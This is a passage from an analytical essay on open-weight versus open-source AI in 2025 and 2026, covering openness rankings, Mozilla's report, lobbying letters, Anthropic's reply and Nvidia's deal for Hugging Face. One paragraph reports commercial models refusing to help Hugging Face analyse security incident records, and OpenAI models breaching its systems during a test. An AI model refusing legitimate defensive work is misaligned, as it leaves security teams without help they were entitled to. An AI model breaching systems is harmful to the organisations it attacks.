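| Research paper | None | Peer-reviewed | None, but a detailed blog post |
| Model card (a standard summary) | Complete | Partial, for Together Computer's chat version | Complete |
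| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Meta's model card for Llama 4 is complete, which a pass-or-fail test would not show. But the card is the easiest part for a company to publish. Dingemanse called the similar Llama 3.1 "at best open weights" and said that weights are the most inscrutable part of a model.

The European Open Source AI Index listed 123 model families on 27 August 2026, apparently ordered from most to least open. SmolLM was fifth, Pythia eighth and Llama 4 86th. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, was third, although BLOOM does not meet the Open Source AI Definition because of its licence. Qwen, which generated some of SmolLM3's training examples, was 118th.

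Meta also had a model in seventeenth place, MobileLLM, whose listed version has fewer than a billion weights. The company evidently knows how to disclose more, and did so for this small model but not for Llama. This fits a commercial strategy better than a principle, though fear of lawsuits could also explain it, since a larger model needs far more text and more of that text may be legally doubtful.

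### Mozilla's sixteen releases

Mozilla's 2026 report on open-source AI found that none of the 16 releases it covers came with "the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". But in the report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praised a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model's weights, data and training code. That model is almost certainly Apertus, which the European index lists second. The finding can be true only if the 16 releases exclude Apertus, SmolLM3 and Pythia. It therefore describes a selection of prominent releases and is weak evidence of how open a model can be.

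Mozilla also confused two standards. Beside the finding it printed "the OSI definition, ten points", but those ten points come from the older Open Source Definition for software, which requires source code and does not cover training data. The requirement for a data recipe comes from the 2024 AI definition. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, has a licence that satisfies the software rules, but the model fails the AI definition. Under the AI definition, which is clearly the one Mozilla meant, the finding is a serious criticism of the large developers, but Mozilla weakened it by printing the wrong definition.

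### Who can afford to use an open model

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Open for Business* that power in the industry would hardly shift if every company published its data. Even the most open projects usually rent their computers from large technology companies. Whoever trains a model makes the important editorial decisions, and a published recipe is little use to people who can't afford to follow it. Running a large model for many users is also expensive. The company that released the model benefits from outsiders' unpaid improvements and sets the standards that others work to. Widder, Whittaker and West accepted that full openness helps with auditing and reuse, and called it necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field.

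Mozilla told the US government in 2024 that openness "can spur competition", but later evidence is mixed. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) counted about 6 million monthly downloads for one version of Llama 3.1, 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for a version of OLMo 2. Pythia's figure is impressive for a two-year-old research model, but well-funded companies had trained all the most popular open models. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's 2026 report, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of computing, at 27%. Developers who gave up on open models cited cost about as often as those who stayed, but complained more about operating the models, which suggests that better tools would help as well as cheaper computing.

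The builders respond by calling for public investment. Tan and colleagues accept most of the objection and propose that governments pay for running and adapting models as well as training them, under institutions that answer to the public. They point to BLOOM, which its developers trained on a French public supercomputer. Apertus has since been trained on one in Switzerland. Critics reply that public technology projects are often slow and that companies can capture them. Tan and colleagues concede the risk, but cite GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as public projects that worked. They also admit that Meta would gain if taxpayers made its models cheaper to run.

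Mozilla took a similar case to European leaders on 13 November 2025, in the open letter *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025). Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative signed it, with some 40 other organisations. They asked President Macron, Chancellor Merz and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to:

- make it easier for public bodies to buy open-source technology;
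- fund the development and upkeep of open-source AI;
- reserve time on publicly funded computers for it;
- release more public-sector data, with protection for privacy;
- train businesses and governments to use it.

Reserved computing time and shared data directly address the concerns of Widder, Whittaker and West. Training SmolLM3 took only a few hundred chips and less than a month, which a public computing centre could plausibly provide, and the Common Pile shows how useful government text can be. The plan is weaker on market power, because a public supercomputer still needs chips, and at present a few companies, above all Nvidia, supply them. The signatories also did not say what a developer should publish in return for public help. They defined open source as technology that is "free to use, inspect, adapt, and share", without mentioning training data. Mistral signed too, although its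 Mixtral model had failed the Open Source Initiative's trial. None of the five requests would require a company that trained on public computers to disclose its training data.

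## Meta's change of course, the open-weights letter and the sale of Hugging Face, 2025 to 2026

When the builders wrote to European leaders in November 2025, Meta had already stopped releasing new open models. Its next flagship series, Muse Spark, was proprietary. Meta stopped about two years after Joelle Pineau said in 2023 that she didn't know whether it would still be sharing its models in five years.

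Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open release in more than a year, on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta compressed each of the model's 30 billion weights to four bits, which cut the memory needed from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. In Meta's own tests, it beat two models of similar size, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

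Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data that Muse Spark had generated. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and the Llama 2 licence had barred rivals from doing it.

Meta's decision to give away a smaller model and keep its strongest one to itself fits either a commercial motive or a cautious one, because the smaller model hardly competes with the strongest and can do less harm.

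Safety concerns don't easily explain what Meta withheld. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, pointed out in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that companies that release only weights withhold the raw data, how they prepared it and the exact training method. Outsiders therefore can't remove the Reddit posts from the training data and retrain the model to see whether it becomes safer, or check whether the data already included the questions in a popular test. Marcus suspected that copyright was part of the reason for this secrecy, much as Stella Biderman had told the Senate in 2023.

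Mark Zuckerberg used the right term, "open-weight", as Marcus acknowledged, but The New York Times and SiliconANGLE called the model open source, so Meta still got the publicity after correcting its language. In an essay published that day, Zuckerberg promised more open releases and asked the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to them.

### The threat of a ban

By then the builders and the large companies were already lobbying together. In July a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had performed almost as well as the best American models and alarmed Silicon Valley, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The Trump administration was divided. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, championed open weights, while other officials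 accused Chinese companies of copying American models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that the two companies, the leading American developers of closed models, were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the United States should not ban the Chinese models.

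A ban would have hurt developers as well as chip makers. Hugging Face had used Alibaba's Qwen3 to write training examples for SmolLM3. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face's site over the previous year, the largest share of any country.

### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft organised it, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and Huang described himself as a co-author. Hugging Face and Mozilla were among the first signatories, along with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz. EleutherAI signed later and appears on Microsoft's copy of the letter, which had more than 270 names by 3 August. The Open Source Initiative and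 the Allen Institute for AI are not on that list, though they may not have been asked to sign.

Much of the argument is economic. A start-up or university can adapt an advanced model without training one from scratch, use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for an expensive one only when necessary. Because many organisations can run the same weights, model developers, cloud companies and chip makers all have to compete. Customers keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier.

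The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a long-established way of learning from existing technology. They accepted that some people extract value from closed models unlawfully, but wanted the legal remedies to be narrow.

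The letter opens by comparing the choice facing the United States with the situation of the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose movement produced software that now supports most of the internet. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those programmers published what people needed to rebuild their software, and weights alone are not enough to rebuild a model. The signatories were careful to write "open-weight" and never called such models open source, but the comparison gives the models much of the credit they used to get from being called open source.

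The letter was easy to sign because it required no promises from signatories. It includes no call for companies to publish training data or code, improve their licences or even release another model. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models and Axios had reported OpenAI's warnings about open weights only days earlier. OpenAI had, however, released gpt-oss in August 2025.

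The differences from the joint statement that Mozilla published in 2023 are considerable:

| | Joint statement, October 2023 | Open-weights letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 1,821 people | More than 270 companies and organisations |
| Occasion | The UK's AI Safety Summit | Possible US restrictions on open-weight models |
| What they defended | Openness, which they left undefined | Open weights, which anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run" |
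| Main argument | Public access and scrutiny make AI safer | Open weights spread the benefits of AI and strengthen American leadership |
| Requests | Independent research, public scrutiny and accountability, lower barriers for newcomers | Computing, shared datasets and testing tools, no premature restrictions |

The newer wording describes more accurately what the companies release, and the critics of open washing deserve some credit for that. But the 2023 signatories had also wanted tools to help regulators monitor large systems, and the 2026 letter has nothing comparable. In its own 2026 report, Mozilla criticised the lack of information about training data, and it could at least have tried to include that complaint in the letter.

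In return, the builders gained Microsoft's and Meta's support for the request for public computing and data that they had made to European leaders the year before. A better definition of openness would also have done little for them if Washington had banned a class of open models.

### Anthropic's reply

The signatories acknowledged the main danger, which is that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can study and adapt. They added that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

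This is a reasonable case against a ban, but a developer can't use it to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. The signatories favoured "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but by the time anyone had demonstrated a harm, the developer would be unable to recall the weights.

Anthropic had not signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would shield American AI developers from competition but would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He was more worried that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models, and he pointed out that it could keep them secret.

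He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control, but he disagreed about safety. He thought it at least as likely that wide access to powerful models would help attackers more than defenders, or make safeguards harder to develop. He worried most about biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years.

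Amodei proposed three measures:

- stricter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale;
- mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

The third is the best answer in this exchange to the problem of recall, because the test results arrive while the developer can still decide not to publish. Jason Matheny of RAND had asked for much the same thing in 2023, and Mark Surman had accepted minimum standards for all projects. Amodei also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and these would probably exempt EleutherAI's models. He did not say who would run the tests or where to set the threshold, both of which builders have good reason to care about.

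Anthropic's commercial interest is as clear as Nvidia's. It sells access to closed models, and Axios noted that it and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. Cheap open models could cut both companies' profit margins. Two of Amodei's three measures would slow the Chinese developers whose models are the most popular alternative. Axios concluded that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights, and the positions companies took in July mostly fit this pattern. OpenAI fits less well, since it warned about open-weight models and then signed a letter defending them.

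### Delangue and Biderman in 2026

Clem Delangue thought the biggest risk in AI was concentration of power. He told the Financial Times that open models help to fight it, in a remark quoted by the venture firm Betaworks. He argued on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast in July that the industry needs competition rather than consolidation, according to the episode's description (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*).

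He used the Chinese share of downloads to press American companies to release more open models. He told CNBC that Chinese developers build openly on one another's work, while the major American labs are "building in silos". He said he wouldn't be surprised if China also led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Stan remarked that this view is convenient for a company whose business is hosting open models. Download counts also exclude everyone who uses a closed model over the internet, so they are a better measure of who gives models away than of who makes the best ones. Still, the complaint was justified in the case of Meta, which had not yet released Muse Glimmer.

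In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face asked commercial American models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the records contained attack code and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines. "We defended ourselves with an open model", Delangue told CBS, adding that the safeguards on commercial services had made them useless for the job.

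This incident, in which closed models did the damage and an open-weight model helped to investigate it, is the concrete example that the 2023 statement lacked. But it is one case, and the closed developers could fix the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted service. It is also an argument only for open weights, because Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run without anyone's permission and would have gained little that week from seeing GLM's training data.

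Biderman took a similar view on cybersecurity. In August she said on a podcast that she saw no reason to believe wide access to AI would help attackers more than defenders in the long run, and that giving defenders access "on average increases the security of the world". But in other remarks, collected in *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* (2026), she said that if the goal is to make the world as safe as possible, people should not be developing frontier models at all, "just full stop". She thought the way to a safer world was to make AI systems less agentic, meaning less able to act on their own.

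These views are compatible. Someone can wish that nobody would build the most powerful models and still think that, once companies have built them, a few companies should not control all access. But the views of Biderman, EleutherAI's director, differ greatly from those of Delangue, who wanted American labs to share more so that they could keep up with China. Her views also make EleutherAI's signature on a letter about American leadership seem odd. Biderman argued for access on cybersecurity grounds, which leaves Amodei's concern about biology unanswered. She took some pride in EleutherAI's being a non-profit, which she called "vanishingly rare".

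### Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face

On 3 September, less than seven weeks after that podcast description praised competition over consolidation, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion is cash for shareholders and up to $1 billion is stock to retain employees, according to the summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing in secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) calculated in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price was roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue.

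Huang wrote that Delangue had approached him. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment in 2025, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Delangue now said the company needed more computing power, support and visibility. He and his two co-founders plan to stay and run it as an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, The Stack reported.

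Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would keep hosting models from every developer and supporting rival chips and clouds, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy a model from it. Nvidia also presented itself as a committed member of the community, saying it was the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

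Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in open models. Seven companies provide about 70% of its revenue, according to an estimate by portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Some of its biggest customers, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, are also developing their own chips. If good models are cheap and plentiful, many more organisations will run them, and Nvidia can sell chips to those organisations instead of depending on a few large customers. Ellerbroek said the aim was to turn models and cloud computing into cheap commodities, so that more of the profit goes to the chip maker.

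Nvidia's motive is easier for builders to accept than Meta's. Meta benefits from giving models away only while doing so helps its other businesses, and it stopped for a year. Nvidia benefits from almost any model that people run, whoever made it. But it wants variety only in models, and would prefer that everyone bought their chips from Nvidia.

The promise of neutrality is credible up to a point, because developers could leave a site that worked only with Nvidia's products. But the promise only means that nobody has to use Nvidia's hardware, so Nvidia could still make its own chips the default or the option that works best. Axios said this kind of steering was the thing to watch. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, pointed to another advantage Nvidia would have even if it kept its promise. It would see which models and datasets were gaining popularity weeks before the technology press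 reported it.

Hugging Face's mix of shareholders had offered some protection against favouritism. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon all held shares, and because they compete in chips, each had a reason to object if the site favoured a rival. The sale would leave Nvidia as the sole owner. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

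The sale is hard to reconcile with Delangue's warnings about concentrated power, because the main public library of open models would belong to Nvidia, the dominant supplier of the chips that run them. The best defence is that Hugging Face needed a richer owner to keep serving millions of developers, and that a chip maker is less likely than a model developer to close the site to competitors. Betaworks praised the deal and said the market was proving Delangue right about openness. The deal would also give Nvidia a new reason to lobby for open weights. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's filing warned investors that government limits on open-source models could affect the platform.

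### After Huang

Huang resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a successor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). Delangue called it a sad day and said Hugging Face would fight harder than ever for open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique. Huang had personally given the assurances about neutrality, so his departure made them less certain.

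Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called Huang's resignation a major setback for open models in the United States. He thought Nvidia still had the same financial reasons to support them, but Huang had been "flooding the zone with funding" as a founder's ambitious bet. Lambert expected much of that funding to end as Huang's successors concentrated on delivering chips. If he is right, continued funding depends both on a company's commercial interest in openness and on its leaders believing the bet will pay off, and builders have no say in who those leaders are.

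The sale had not closed by mid-November. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.
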